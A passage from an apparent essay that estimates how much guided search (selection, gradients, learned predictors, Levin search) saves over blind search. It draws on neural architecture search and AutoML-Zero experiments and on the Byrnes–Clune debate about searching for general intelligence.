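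**speedup = (guided *p* ÷ blind *p*) × (blind *e* ÷ guided *e*) ÷ (1 + *c* ÷ guided *e*)**

The last bracket is the overhead of choosing proposals.

Suppose one random design in 10¹² is good enough, and a guide raises this to one in 10⁶. The search then needs a million times fewer proposals. The guide has supplied about 20 bits of information, because each bit halves the possibilities and 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Yudkowsky's essay on Read the Sequences measures the power of an optimisation process in a similar way, by how improbable its results would be if designs were picked at random from the design space.

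A test that takes one-fiftieth of the work raises the speedup to 50 million. If choosing a proposal takes as much work as this reduced test, the overhead is 2 and the speedup drops to 25 million. If choosing takes as much work as the original full test, the overhead is 51 and the speedup is about 980,000, so there is no gain from using the reduced test.

The formula leaves out one-time work at the start, such as training the guide. It also leaves out delays that no search can shorten, which still limit overall progress.

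### Cheap tests that make mistakes

A cheap test usually serves as a filter, and whatever passes it goes on to the full test. Let *s* be the share of good designs that pass, *f* the share of bad designs that pass, and *r* the cost of the cheap test as a fraction of the full one. When good designs are very rare, the filter speeds up the search by about *s*/(*r* + *f*). With *r* = 1/50:

| Good designs that pass | Bad designs that pass | Speedup over full tests alone |
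|---|---|---|
| All | None | 50 |
| All | 10% | 8.3 |
| Half | 10% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.83 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.083 |

In the fourth row, the filter passes good and bad designs equally often, so it only adds work. In the last row, it passes bad designs more often than good ones, and the search takes twelve times as much work as it would with no filter. If a filter rejects every good design, the search can never succeed.

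Even if the first test took no work at all, the second row would rise only from 8.3 to 10, because the full tests of bad designs would then account for all the work. The full test is still needed, because if one design in a million is good and 10% of the bad ones pass the first test, only about one in 100,000 of the designs that pass is good.

### Selection and recombination

The simplest guide is the score of the current design. Hill-climbing, a form of *local search*, uses nothing else, so it helps only if similar designs tend to have similar scores. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) formalizes this condition and proves that, under certain circumstances, it is enough for local search to outperform blind search.

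Evolution adds recombination, which can greatly speed up the search. The physicist David MacKay (1999) modelled a genome as *G* genes, each either right or wrong, with fitness equal to the number of right ones. In this model, the population gains at most about one bit of information per generation with mutation alone, but can gain on the order of √*G* bits with recombination.

The square root comes from the spread of fitness in the population. If about half of the *G* genes are right and they vary independently, the number of right genes follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √*G*/2. The fitter half of the population averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so breeding from that half adds about 0.4√*G* right genes. Recombination then mixes the survivors' genes and restores much of the spread. With 10,000 genes, the first generation adds about 40 right genes. In a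 large population with thorough mixing, getting from half right to nearly all right takes around 200 generations, compared with about 5,000 when each generation adds one right gene.

Yudkowsky argues in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* that if half the children die, the gene pool can acquire at most one bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. But the survival or death of *N* animals involves many yes/no outcomes. Without recombination, a lineage benefits only from its own outcomes. Recombination can bring together genes that selection favoured in different animals, so the one-bit limit does not hold in MacKay's model.

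It is less clear whether MacKay's model holds for real animals. Critics object that fitness is never a simple sum over genes. When genes matter only in combination, recombination can break up a good set, as it did in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

Mutation also destroys information that selection has already gained. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding Analysed as a Communication Channel*, imagines an imprisoned geneticist, Alice, who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. Her colleague Bob catches one fly from the final generation and reads its genome. The longest message she can send measures how much information selection can maintain against mutation. Without sex, the limit is of the order of (log *N*)/*u*, where *N* is the population size and *u* the mutation rate per gene, while with sex it is proportional to 1/*u*².

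With one mutation per thousand genes and a thousand flies, this comes to roughly 10,000 bits without sex and 115,000 with it. The larger figure requires a genome much longer than 115,000 genes, in which each gene is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Watkins's model also adds the genes' effects independently and lets a child draw each gene from a different parent, so the objection to MacKay's model applies here too.

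### Gradients

Selection uses only each candidate's score. A program that can also calculate how the score depends on every part of the candidate gets much more information from each test. For example, the *gradient* of a network's error is a list of slopes, one per weight, that gives the direction to adjust all the weights at once.

A searcher who could see only scores would have to change the digit-reading network's 79,400 weights one at a time to get the same list, which takes 79,401 evaluations. Learning from an image takes only about three times as much computation as reading it, so using the gradient reduces the computation by a factor of about 26,000. This factor grows in proportion to the number of weights and would be about 3 × 10¹¹ for a trillion weights.

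Random mutation does not need the full list, but the number of trials it needs grows in the same way. With *n* weights, a random direction is almost at right angles to the steepest slope, and only about 1/√*n* of a step goes along that slope. For the small network, that is 1/282. If the error surface is a perfectly round bowl, mutations of the best possible size reduce the distance to the bottom by a fraction of about 0.2/*n* per trial on average, so halving the distance takes about 270,000 trials. Following the gradient downhill in such a bowl leads straight to the bottom. Real error surfaces are stretched and bent, which slows gradient methods too, so their advantage over mutation may be smaller in practice.

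Gradients are harder to use in a search over architectures, because a network can have two layers or three but nothing in between. Some methods in *neural architecture search*, the automated search for network designs, get around this by temporarily blending the options. *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2022), describes how one such method, DARTS, makes the choices continuous during the search and turns them back into definite choices at the end. The final design is therefore not quite the one that the gradients improved.

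*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026), a review, treats architecture search as an outer problem of choosing the architecture and an inner problem of finding its weights. It concludes that methods built on the mathematics of such nested problems are generally more accurate and efficient than methods that sample architectures. Shukla, Sinha and Hamid also promote their own method of this kind in the review, so an independent comparison would be better evidence.

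### Learned predictors and reused training

A learned model can propose designs, which raises *p*, or predict their scores, which lowers *e*. White and colleagues give the example of learning-curve extrapolation, which estimates a candidate's final performance from the early part of its training. A predictor first needs examples to learn from. If a search would take 10,000 full evaluations without a predictor, and training one takes 1,000 and checking the designs it ranks highest takes another 100, the speedup is about 9, however quickly the predictor runs.

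Reusing earlier training also reduces the computation each test needs. A candidate that differs from its parent by one layer can start with the parent's weights. If it then needs a tenth of the usual training, evaluating it takes about a tenth of the computation. *One-shot* methods let many architectures share one set of weights. White and colleagues report that this often speeds up the search substantially, but that much later research has tried to make these methods more reliable. Shared weights may suit some architectures better than others, in which case the search ranks them wrongly.

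### Levin's universal search

A search with almost no guidance provides a baseline for measuring how much computation guidance saves. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published such a method, which tries every possible program and favours only the short ones. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes it as a series of rounds. The first round allows two steps in total, and each later round allows twice as many as the one before. In a round that allows *t* steps, a program that is *l* bits long runs for at most *t* × 2⁻ˡ steps. These shares add up to no more than *t* because no program is the beginning of another. The search stops when a program has provably solved the problem.

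Suppose the right program is *l* bits long and takes *t\** steps, including the time to check its answer. It can finish once the budget reaches 2ˡ × *t\**. The earlier rounds together use less than the last one, so the whole search takes less than:

**2ˡ⁺¹ × *t\****

(If the doubling budget overshoots, the total can be up to twice as large.)

For a 100-bit program, about as long as twelve letters of text, the factor is 2¹⁰¹, or 2.5 × 10³⁰. If the program runs for a million steps, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second could need 80 billion years to find it. Knowledge that shortens the program's description halves this time for each bit saved.

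| Length of the program in bits | Factor | Time to find a million-step program |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 80 billion years |
| 80 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 77,000 years |
| 60 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 27 days |
| 40 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 2 seconds |

For a general intelligence, *t\** would have to include the system's education. If that took as much computation as a human childhood, estimated in the previous section at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, Cotra's evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough for a Levin search only up to programs of 56 bits, or seven characters. A blind search over programs would therefore need far more computation than evolution did unless the right program were extremely short.

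Several people have tried to remove the exponential factor. Marcus Hutter's method searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast. This reduces the multiplying factor to 5 but adds a fixed amount of running time that is exponential in the length of the proof. Chedid claims a factor of about the square of the proof's length, but his derivation seems to leave out the time spent finding the proof. In a round with time limit *t*, his algorithm writes out only *t* × 2⁻ˡ characters of a proof of length *l*, so the time limit needed to complete a proof still grows exponentially with its length.

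A more practical idea, which Chedid credits to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, is to build new programs from old solutions. With 256 solutions in a library, a reference to one takes eight bits. If five references can replace a 100-bit program, the description shrinks to 40 bits and the search takes 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, times less computation. Somebody first has to find those five solutions, which requires easier problems that happen to need them.

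Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. His system, OOPS, built programs out of 73 basic instructions. An earlier version with 71 instructions ran for a week on a personal computer without solving the puzzle for more than three disks. Schmidhuber then had the system start with an easier task, writing a row of 1s followed by an equal number of 2s. It found a general solution to that task in about 0.3 days, and within two to three more days it had a program that solved the Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks.

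The Hanoi program began with three instructions that made the earlier program's ingredients more likely to appear in the rest of the code, rather than using the earlier program as a part. This raised the probability of the solution from 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, a factor of about 2,000, or 11 bits. Schmidhuber estimates that the search would otherwise have taken several years. Earlier solutions did not always help, since the system's general solution to the easier task had gained nothing from the first few cases it solved. He also calculates that keeping only the seven most useful instructions, chosen with hindsight, would raise the probability to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, but the resulting language could no longer express every program.

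Faster hardware helps little when search time grows exponentially with the number of bits to be found. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the Sun, working at the limits set by physics, might find 200 additional bits of a program in a minute if the program ran for 10²⁰ steps. He expects such searches to fail for 300 additional bits, even within the next few centuries.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

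No method of search guides well on every problem, as David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact conditions. The search space and the set of possible scores are finite. An algorithm picks designs one at a time, without repeats, and the only information it receives about each design is its score. Across all possible ways of assigning scores to designs, any two algorithms reach a given level of performance on exactly the same number of assignments, whatever the number of evaluations and the measure of performance.

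The *sharpened* theorem deals with smaller classes of problems, with every problem in the class equally likely. All algorithms perform equally well on average over a class if and only if the class is *closed under permutation*. This means that if the class contains one assignment of scores to designs, it also contains every reordering of those scores among the designs. Igel and Toussaint extend this to problems of unequal probability. All algorithms then perform equally well on average if and only if any two assignments that are reorderings of each other are equally likely.

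Suppose exactly one of four designs is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. A failed test doesn't show which of the others is good, so every algorithm takes 2.5 tries on average. In general, with |X| designs of which *n* are good, the average number of tries over all arrangements is (|X| + 1)/(*n* + 1). If somebody learns that the good design is one of the first two, the problem is no longer closed under permutation, and an algorithm that starts with those two needs only 1.5 tries on average.

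Real design problems have structure of this kind. A network with 101 units in its middle layer will probably score about the same as one with 100. Igel and Toussaint prove that a class cannot be closed under permutation if neighbouring designs never differ in score by the largest amount possible in that class, because some reordering of the scores would put the best design next to the worst. A limit on the number of local optima can also prevent a class from being closed. Closed classes are also rare. With four designs and two possible scores, only 31 of the 65,535 possible classes are closed.

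The theorems therefore put no limit on the speedup in a structured space, and they are consistent with the 50,000-fold gain in the example of twenty separate choices. But they imply that the gain has to come from a match between the algorithm and the problem. Igel and Toussaint call a class that is not closed a possible "Free Appetizer", because some algorithm will do better on it than another by some measure, but nothing guarantees which one or by how much.

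Some of the theorems' other conditions also fail in practice. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) points out that real algorithms may test the same design twice, which breaks the equality. Repeating a test is a waste, though, if its result never varies. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that no such theorem holds for scores defined over the real numbers, except in a few extreme cases. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) compares algorithms on restricted sets of small problems and presents their unequal efficiency as a challenge to the theorem's universality. The sharpened theorem already allows unequal efficiency on any of those sets that are not closed under permutation.

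### When guidance makes a search worse

A guide that speeds up one search can slow down another. In a *deceptive landscape*, improvements in the score lead away from the best design. Suppose a design consists of ten yes/no choices and scores one point for every "no", except that ten "yes" answers score eleven. A hill-climber starts from a random design, flips each choice in turn and keeps each change that raises the score. Of the 1,024 starting points, only two lead to the best design, and the rest lead to ten "no" answers. Each climb takes 11 evaluations, so restarting from random designs until one climb finds the best design takes about 5,600 evaluations on average. Going through the designs in random order without repeats takes about 510, so the guided search needs about eleven times as many evaluations.

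A design with ten "no" answers is a *local optimum*, meaning that no single change improves it although a better design exists. A search can sometimes escape by changing several things at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of changes. With 100 yes/no choices, there are 100 ways to change one, 4,950 ways to change two and about 75 million ways to change five. Starting again from a different design works better if a reasonable share of starting points lead to the best design.

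The search space may also exclude the answer. White and colleagues describe the choice of space as a trade-off between human bias and efficiency. A small space built from hand-picked parts is quicker to search, while a large one built from simpler parts takes longer but might contain a truly new design. In the most popular kind of space, the search is limited to designing one or two small modules, called cells, which are repeated within a fixed outer structure. Among these cell-based spaces, NAS-Bench-101 contains 423,624 architectures, DARTS 10¹⁸ and NASNet 10³⁵. Picking out one architecture takes about 19 bits in NAS-Bench-101 and 116 in NASNet, but even NASNet contains no networks with a different outer structure.

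Running an undirected search alongside a guided one limits the time lost to a bad guide. When it is unclear which of two methods is better, Schmidhuber suggests running both side by side with half the computing time each, which takes at most about twice as long as running the better one alone. In the deceptive example, the combined search would therefore take at most about twice as long as random trial. For a general intelligence, that might still be far more computing time than anyone has.

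## Random and guided search compared in machine-learning experiments

The speedup formula depends on how often blind and guided proposals succeed, which researchers have measured for small neural networks. The usual experiment compares a guided search with a *random-search baseline*, which draws designs at random on the same budget and keeps the best. The best-known comparisons date from 2017 to 2020. Their networks are tiny by 2026 standards, but researchers can repeat a search many times with small networks, which would take too much compute with large ones.

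### One architecture search from start to finish

In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues searched for networks that classify CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories. They fixed the network's outer structure and searched only for two cells, one that keeps the size of the image and one that halves its height and width.

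Each cell has five blocks, and each block requires five choices: two inputs, an operation for each input, and a way of combining the results. Most of the 13 available operations are convolutions, which slide a small filter across the image, or pooling, which summarises neighbouring values. The two cells require 50 choices in all, which allow about 5 × 10³⁶ sequences. Many of these sequences describe the same network, so the number is consistent with the 10³⁵ architectures that White and colleagues count in this space.

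A small network called the controller makes the 50 choices one after another. For each choice, it gives every option a probability, and the program picks one at random using these probabilities. A worker machine then builds a small network from the resulting cells, trains it for 20 passes through the images and measures its accuracy on 5,000 images kept out of training. After every 20 networks, the program uses *reinforcement learning*, or learning from rewards, to adjust the controller so that choices from accurate networks become more probable and choices from poor ones less so. The search stopped after 20,000 networks, or about 1,000 adjustments, and the 250 best designs were then fully trained to find the winner.

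The search ran on about 500 graphics chips (GPUs) for four days, a total of 2,000 GPU-days, or 2.4 GPU-hours per network. (The paper gives the total as 2,000 GPU-hours, which must be a slip.) An earlier search by two members of the same team used 800 GPUs for 28 days. After allowing for the faster chips, Zoph and colleagues estimate that the new search was about seven times as efficient. They credit this to searching for a cell instead of a whole network, so the gain came more from a better search space than from a better search method.

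The largest network built from the winning cells misclassified 2.40% of the test images; the previous record was 2.56%. Another network, built from more copies of the same cells, was trained from scratch on the much larger ImageNet collection. It classified 82.7% of images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design.

The random baseline chose among all options with equal probability. When both methods had tested the same number of networks, the best design from reinforcement learning was more than one percentage point more accurate than the best from random search. Its top five and top 25 designs were also more accurate on average. Zoph and colleagues still describe random search as only slightly worse. They note that the gap was smaller than in the earlier study, and take this as a sign that the new search space was well constructed.

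This comparison used accuracy after 20 passes of training. Fully trained networks from different searches often differ by only a few tenths of a point, so a one-point gap at this stage may shrink with further training. The gap also can't be converted into a speedup without knowing how many more random designs it would take to close it.

### Random search with a fairer budget

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) suspected that guided methods looked good partly because they had been compared with weak alternatives. ENAS, then a leading method, used a reinforcement-learning controller to choose among designs that shared weights. The ENAS paper compared it with a single random architecture. DARTS blends the design options and adjusts the blend by gradient descent. The DARTS paper compared it with eight random designs on a text task and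 24 on CIFAR-10.

Li and Talwalkar tried hundreds of random designs by stopping the poor ones early. Every design trained for one pass through the data. The best quarter continued to four passes, the best quarter of those to 16, and so on up to 300. Each stage tested a quarter as many designs for four times as long, so the five stages each took about the same amount of computation, and a design received about five passes on average instead of 300. The average time per design fell from half a GPU-day to nine minutes on the text task, and from four GPU-hours to 19 minutes on CIFAR-10.

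The text task was to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The score is *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words the network chooses among, so lower is better.

| Search | Perplexity on text | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 8 or 24 designs | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random with early stopping, over 300 or 700 designs | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% (best run) |
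| ENAS, as tested by the developers of DARTS | 58.6 | 2.91% (best run) |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |

Li and Talwalkar conclude that random search with early stopping does at least as well as ENAS on both tasks. On text, random search did almost as well as the published ENAS result and clearly better than ENAS did in the later test. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce the published figure with the code released by ENAS's developers. On CIFAR-10, their conclusion is based on best runs. The architecture selected by random search had an error of 2.85% in the best of ten training runs, slightly below the 2.89% for ENAS, but its average over the ten was 3.03%. Random search also used more computing time on CIFAR-10. It took nine GPU-days, while one ENAS search took half a GPU-day according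 to the published figure and six in a repeat by others.

DARTS still performed better than random search with early stopping. On CIFAR-10, its published error was 0.53 points lower than that of the weak random baseline. Early stopping closed 0.26 points of this gap without any guidance, although with about twice the computation. About half of the apparent benefit of guidance could therefore be obtained by testing more designs, with less computation for each.

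The method in the last row of the table has no guidance but keeps another shortcut, shared weights. Li and Talwalkar trained one set of weights, using a different random architecture for each small batch of data, and then used these weights to score thousands of random designs. This gave the best result on the text task of any architecture search they compared, but a second run reached only 56.5. The two runs differed by more than DARTS and random search did. On CIFAR-10, six runs gave errors from 2.85% to 3.00%. Many papers reported only a single run of each method, which can't settle which method is better when the differences are this small.

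A network designed by people reached a perplexity of 54.4, which was better than that of any network found by the automated searches in the comparison. Part of its advantage came from an improved output layer that the searches did not use.

Early stopping also led to mistakes of the kind described in the previous section. When Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS, it produced four candidate designs. The design that was best after 100 passes of training, with an error of 7.51%, was the worst after 600 passes, when the design that had been third was the best.

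One suggestion is to report a method's "multiple of random search", which is how many times as much computation random search would need to do equally well. This is the speedup defined earlier, and few papers of the period measured it.

### A space in which every design has been tested

NAS-Bench-101 made such measurements much easier. It is a public dataset of results from training all 423,624 networks in a small search space three times each on CIFAR-10. Anyone can now replay a search hundreds of times with very little computing by looking up the scores. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* that training every network once would take about 25 years on one of Google's AI chips.

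Wen and colleagues ran each method 600 times on this data. Each run had access to one validation score for each network it trained, and at the end it selected the network with the highest score. The researchers then recorded that network's accuracy on separate test images.

| Method | Networks trained | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2,000 | 93.66% |
| Evolution | 2,000 | 93.97% |
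| Evolution | 5,000 | 94.04% |
| Learned predictor | about 220 | 94.04% |
| Picking the best of all validation scores | 423,624 | 94.18% |

One network in the space has a test accuracy of 94.32%, but even a search that compared every validation score would pick a slightly worse one, with 94.18%. That makes 94.18% the fairer upper limit. Random search ended 0.52 percentage points below it and evolution 0.21, so evolution's shortfall was about 60% smaller. Results for both methods varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point, so a single random run could easily beat a single evolutionary one.

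Wen and colleagues trained 172 random networks and fitted a model that predicts a network's accuracy from its architecture. They then applied the model to the rest of the search space and trained only the most promising networks. This method needed about 23 times fewer trained networks than evolutionary search to reach the same test accuracy, including the 172 used to fit the model. With only 43 or 86 examples, the model was too inaccurate to pick good candidates. It also needed a separate first stage to filter out hopeless designs, such as networks made only of pooling operations.

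Later research has mostly moved towards methods that exploit what is special about neural networks, such as sharing weights and following gradients. White and colleagues describe a parallel effort, beginning with NAS-Bench-101, to make experiments repeatable.

### How far random sampling gets

Random search did well in these spaces because the best of a large random sample usually ranks near the top of the whole space. When the space is ordered from best to worst, *k* random designs divide it into *k* + 1 intervals that are equal on average. The best of them therefore has on average a share 1/(*k* + 1) of the space above it, or roughly 100/*k* percent. With 2,000 samples this is 0.05%, which in NAS-Bench-101 is about 210 networks with higher validation scores.

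The best of 20,000 randomly chosen designs is, on average, in the top 0.005%, however large the search space is. But in NASNet's space of 10³⁵ architectures, the top 0.005% still contains 5 × 10³⁰ architectures.

Whether a high rank is good enough depends on how the scores are distributed. In NAS-Bench-101, random search ends about half a percentage point below the best network that could be picked using validation scores, so networks in the top 0.05% are nearly as good as the best. In a search space where only one design in a trillion works at all, almost every design in the top 0.05% is useless.

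If a share *q* of designs is acceptable, a random search needs about 3/*q* draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the chance that *k* draws all miss is (1 − *q*)ᵏ, which falls to 5% when *k* is about 3/*q*. The table shows the computing time this takes at NASNet's 2.4 GPU-hours per network and at 10,000 programs a second on an ordinary processor core, a speed that the experiments in the next part reached with very small tests.

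| Acceptable designs | Draws needed | At 2.4 GPU-hours each | At 10,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 GPU-days | 0.03 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 GPU-days | 0.3 seconds |
| 1 in 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 8,200 GPU-years | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10¹² | 3 × 10¹² | 820 million GPU-years | 9.5 years |

Architecture spaces contain many good designs because people built them to. White and colleagues report that most popular search spaces borrow heavily from the best hand-made networks. NAS-Bench-101, for example, follows two successful human designs, ResNet and Inception. Zoph and colleagues chose their 13 operations because they were common in the research literature. A random draw from such a space benefits from years of human trial and error. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how undirected search would do where nobody has yet found a design worth copying.

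### Searching for learning algorithms from basic mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed much of this human help by searching for complete learning algorithms, written as short programs that act on a small memory of numbers, vectors and matrices. Each program has three parts. *Setup* runs once, *Predict* produces an answer for an example, and *Learn* runs after each training example and may change the memory. The instructions come from a list of 65 operations that a student might learn at school before calculus, such as adding, multiplying by a matrix or taking a sine. The list contains no derivatives, so a program that learns by following gradients has to compute them from simpler operations.

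The guided method was an evolutionary algorithm that kept a population of programs. At each step, it drew a few programs at random, copied the best of them, usually changed the copy, and deleted the oldest program in the population. A change could add or remove an instruction, replace one of an instruction's arguments, or rewrite one of the program's three parts at random.

#### Rare programs and evolution's advantage

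Real and colleagues measured how rare good programs are, starting with linear regression, one of the easiest tasks in machine learning. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, here eight numbers, and the program has to learn the weights. A program counted as acceptable if its error was smaller than that of a standard hand-written method. They made the search easier by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing each part of the program at the length of a known solution. Even so, only about one random program in 10⁷ was acceptable. For some almost equally simple tasks, the figure was as low as one in 10¹².

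A space becomes this sparse because the chances of getting each instruction right multiply. If each instruction had one chance in 56 of being right, a random search would get four instructions all right about once in 10⁷ draws, and seven about once in 1.7 × 10¹², which is more than 100,000 times rarer. A search that received credit for each correct instruction separately would need only a few hundred draws to get all seven right.

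Evolution accounts for only part of this success. On linear regression, it found acceptable programs five times as often as random search for the same number of evaluations. The true advantage is somewhat larger, because each evolutionary run counted as at most one success. Across the four kinds of task tested, the advantage grew as acceptable programs became rarer. Real and colleagues attribute this to evolution's ability to build on partly correct programs, which can score better than an empty one, whereas random search has to get everything right in a single draw.

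The next task used data from a small neural network with two layers of weights. Random search found no solution, but evolution did. The solution depended on the number of tasks used to score each program. With one task, the evolved program copied the data-generating network's formula and wrote its weights directly into the code, without learning them. With a hundred tasks, each with different weights, fixed weights no longer worked, and evolution produced a program that adjusted its weights using *backpropagation*, the standard way of calculating gradients in a neural network.

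This result is striking, but the search had a lot of help. It could use only operations that occur in a network trained by gradient descent, three for Predict and eight for Learn. The number of instructions was also fixed, at three for Predict and nine for Learn. Somebody who already knew the answer had chosen these operations and lengths, and the search had to find the right way to combine the operations.

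#### With most of the help removed

The main experiments began with empty programs, allowed 58 operations in Predict and Learn, and let the programs vary in length. The programs had to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 categories, such as cats and ships, using shrunken images. Each experiment ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days, equivalent to 137 years on one core. At the paper's reported speeds of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second per core, that is enough time for roughly 10¹³ to 4 × 10¹³ programs.

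In 13 of 20 experiments, the program found by the search beat a hand-designed network with two layers of weights on new pairs of categories. Real and colleagues then tuned the constants in the best program and tested it on full-size images. It was right 84.06% of the time, compared with 82.22% for the hand-designed network and 77.65% for a simpler linear method, both tuned with the same total computation. It was also more accurate than both on three other image collections.

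The winning program contained several ideas that researchers already knew. Removing each in turn and retuning the rest showed how much they mattered:

| Idea in the evolved program | Loss of accuracy without it |
|---|---|
| Adding up the weights from all training steps for use in prediction | 4.11 points |
| Multiplying two versions of the input together | 1.46 points |
| Scaling every gradient to the same length | 1.20 points |
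| Adding noise to the input | 0.16 points |

Evolution did not rediscover convolution, which had been central to image recognition for years, or batch normalisation, which steadies training by comparing examples within a batch. Neither fits into the search space, which has limits that more computation would not have removed. The programs handle one example at a time, so they can't compare examples. They also have no loops or reusable functions, so evolution would have to discover each layer separately in a network with many layers.

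In another set of experiments, the search started from a working neural network designed by humans instead of an empty program, and used a tenth as many cores. It adapted the algorithm to the conditions of the task. When training had to be short, all 30 runs evolved learning steps that shrank over time, compared with three of 30 when there was more time. With only 80 training examples, eight of 30 runs added noise inside the network, a known way to prevent it from memorising the data, while none of 30 did so with 800 examples.

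Researchers also had to correct some of the evolved programs by hand. These programs calculated an important quantity, such as the size of a learning step, in a way that happened to give a good value on the small test tasks but a wrong one on larger images. The researchers had to find the calculation in the code and replace it with a constant they could tune.

### Does anyone need to search for the learning algorithm?

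Of the proposals for designing a general intelligence by automated search, Clune's AI-generating algorithms would leave the most to the search. One part of the search would find architectures, another would find learning rules, and a third would create the environments in which systems learn. His main evidence is that learned components have historically replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning once there was enough data and computation. For example, researchers used to write programs that detected edges and corners in images, until neural networks learned better features.

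AutoML-Zero supports the first two parts of Clune's proposal on a small scale, since a single search produced both a model and its learning rule. It also shows why he includes the third. When the search used only one task, it found a program that had memorised the answer. It needed a variety of tasks before it favoured programs that learn. A search for general intelligence would presumably need a far greater variety, which would make each evaluation longer and require somebody or something to invent the tasks.

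The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) argues in *Against Evolution as an Analogy for How Humans Will Create AGI* that general intelligence is unlikely to arise through a search like evolution. People who compare AI development with evolution imagine an outer search that produces most of the design and an inner algorithm that it finds, which is the intelligence. Byrnes points out that people write learning algorithms themselves. In his comparison, the genome corresponds to the source code of a learning program, a lifetime of learning to training, and an adult's knowledge to the trained model. Evolution corresponds to the programmers' work, perhaps with an automated search over a few settings.

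A simple calculation supports this division. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so it holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, far too many for the genome to specify individually. The genome must instead encode how to build a brain that learns, which makes it closer to a program than to a set of trained weights.

Programmers who can write a workable learning algorithm after a few attempts avoid nearly all the computation needed to test large numbers of candidates. If testing one candidate takes as much computation as a human childhood, estimated earlier at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the computation used to train Grok 4 would be enough to test about 800. Testing 20,000 candidates, as in the NASNet search, would take 24 times as much computation as training Grok 4. If acceptable designs were as rare as AutoML-Zero's programs for linear regression,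 one in 10⁷, finding one at random would take about 12,000 times as much on average. At one in 10¹², it would take more than a billion times as much.

But the programmers' own search also takes work. Backpropagation and convolution came out of decades of mostly failed attempts by many people. In terms of the speedup formula, people's proposals succeed far more often than random ones but take a long time to think of. An automated outer search may be unnecessary, as Byrnes argues, but people may still need many attempts to find what is missing, and nobody knows how much is missing.

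So far, practice has been closer to his picture than to Clune's. For the large language models of the early 2020s, people chose the basic architecture and the learning rule, and gradient descent found the weights. The division has since become less clear, because language models now propose changes to architectures and training code.

### What the "bitter lesson" supports

Defenders of automated search often answer Byrnes with *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton finds that in seventy years of AI research, methods that use growing amounts of computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, building in researchers' knowledge of the subject helped at first, but the resulting methods later lost to more general ones with more computing power. If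 this continues, hand-written learning algorithms should eventually lose to ones found by search.

Sutton's examples do not fully support that conclusion. People wrote the general methods that won, including the deep search that beat the world chess champion and the learning algorithms that mastered Go. The methods that lost relied on hand-coded knowledge of those games. Sutton recommends building in only methods that let a machine discover things, and a hand-written learning algorithm is such a method. His lesson is therefore a good argument against writing a mind's knowledge by hand, which Byrnes does not propose.

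Byrnes's argument would be weaker if a good learning algorithm were itself full of details that are hard to discover. The evidence is mixed. The central idea of backpropagation fits into the nine instructions of AutoML-Zero's Learn function, which suggests that powerful learning rules can be short enough for people to find. But if Clune is right about how many interacting building blocks a general intelligence needs, people may be able to write each block but not work out how to combine them. Automated search would then be most useful for finding the combination.

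The experiments also show that applying Sutton's lesson too early can produce weaker results. AutoML-Zero used little human knowledge and a great deal of computation, and its best program was about two percentage points better than a simple existing network. Architecture searches in spaces built from human ideas produced networks that set records. The comparison might reverse over a longer period, as it did in Sutton's examples, but how long that takes depends on how quickly acceptable designs become rarer as human help is removed.

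### Whether an efficient evolution would still work

Shulman and Bostrom list ways to reduce the computation an outer search needs by removing evolution's waste, but some of that waste may be what made evolution succeed. Natural selection kept vast numbers of lineages alive for reasons unrelated to intelligence, and a structure later used for thinking may first have spread because it helped an animal move or digest. A search that scores every candidate on intelligence would discard those ancestors. Following the score closely can then be worse than ignoring it, as in the deceptive landscape of the previous section. The savings therefore don't simply multiply, because a shortcut that reduces the computation per test may also make success rarer.

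Real and colleagues tested several changes to their evolutionary search, and the results give some idea of how this works on a small scale. They ran each version 30 times, using 1,000 cores for each search, and measured how often the search beat a plain neural network. Each version except the last kept the changes from the one before.

| Version of the search | Runs that beat the plain network |
|---|---|
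| Separate populations | 0% |
| With programs exchanged between populations | 0% |
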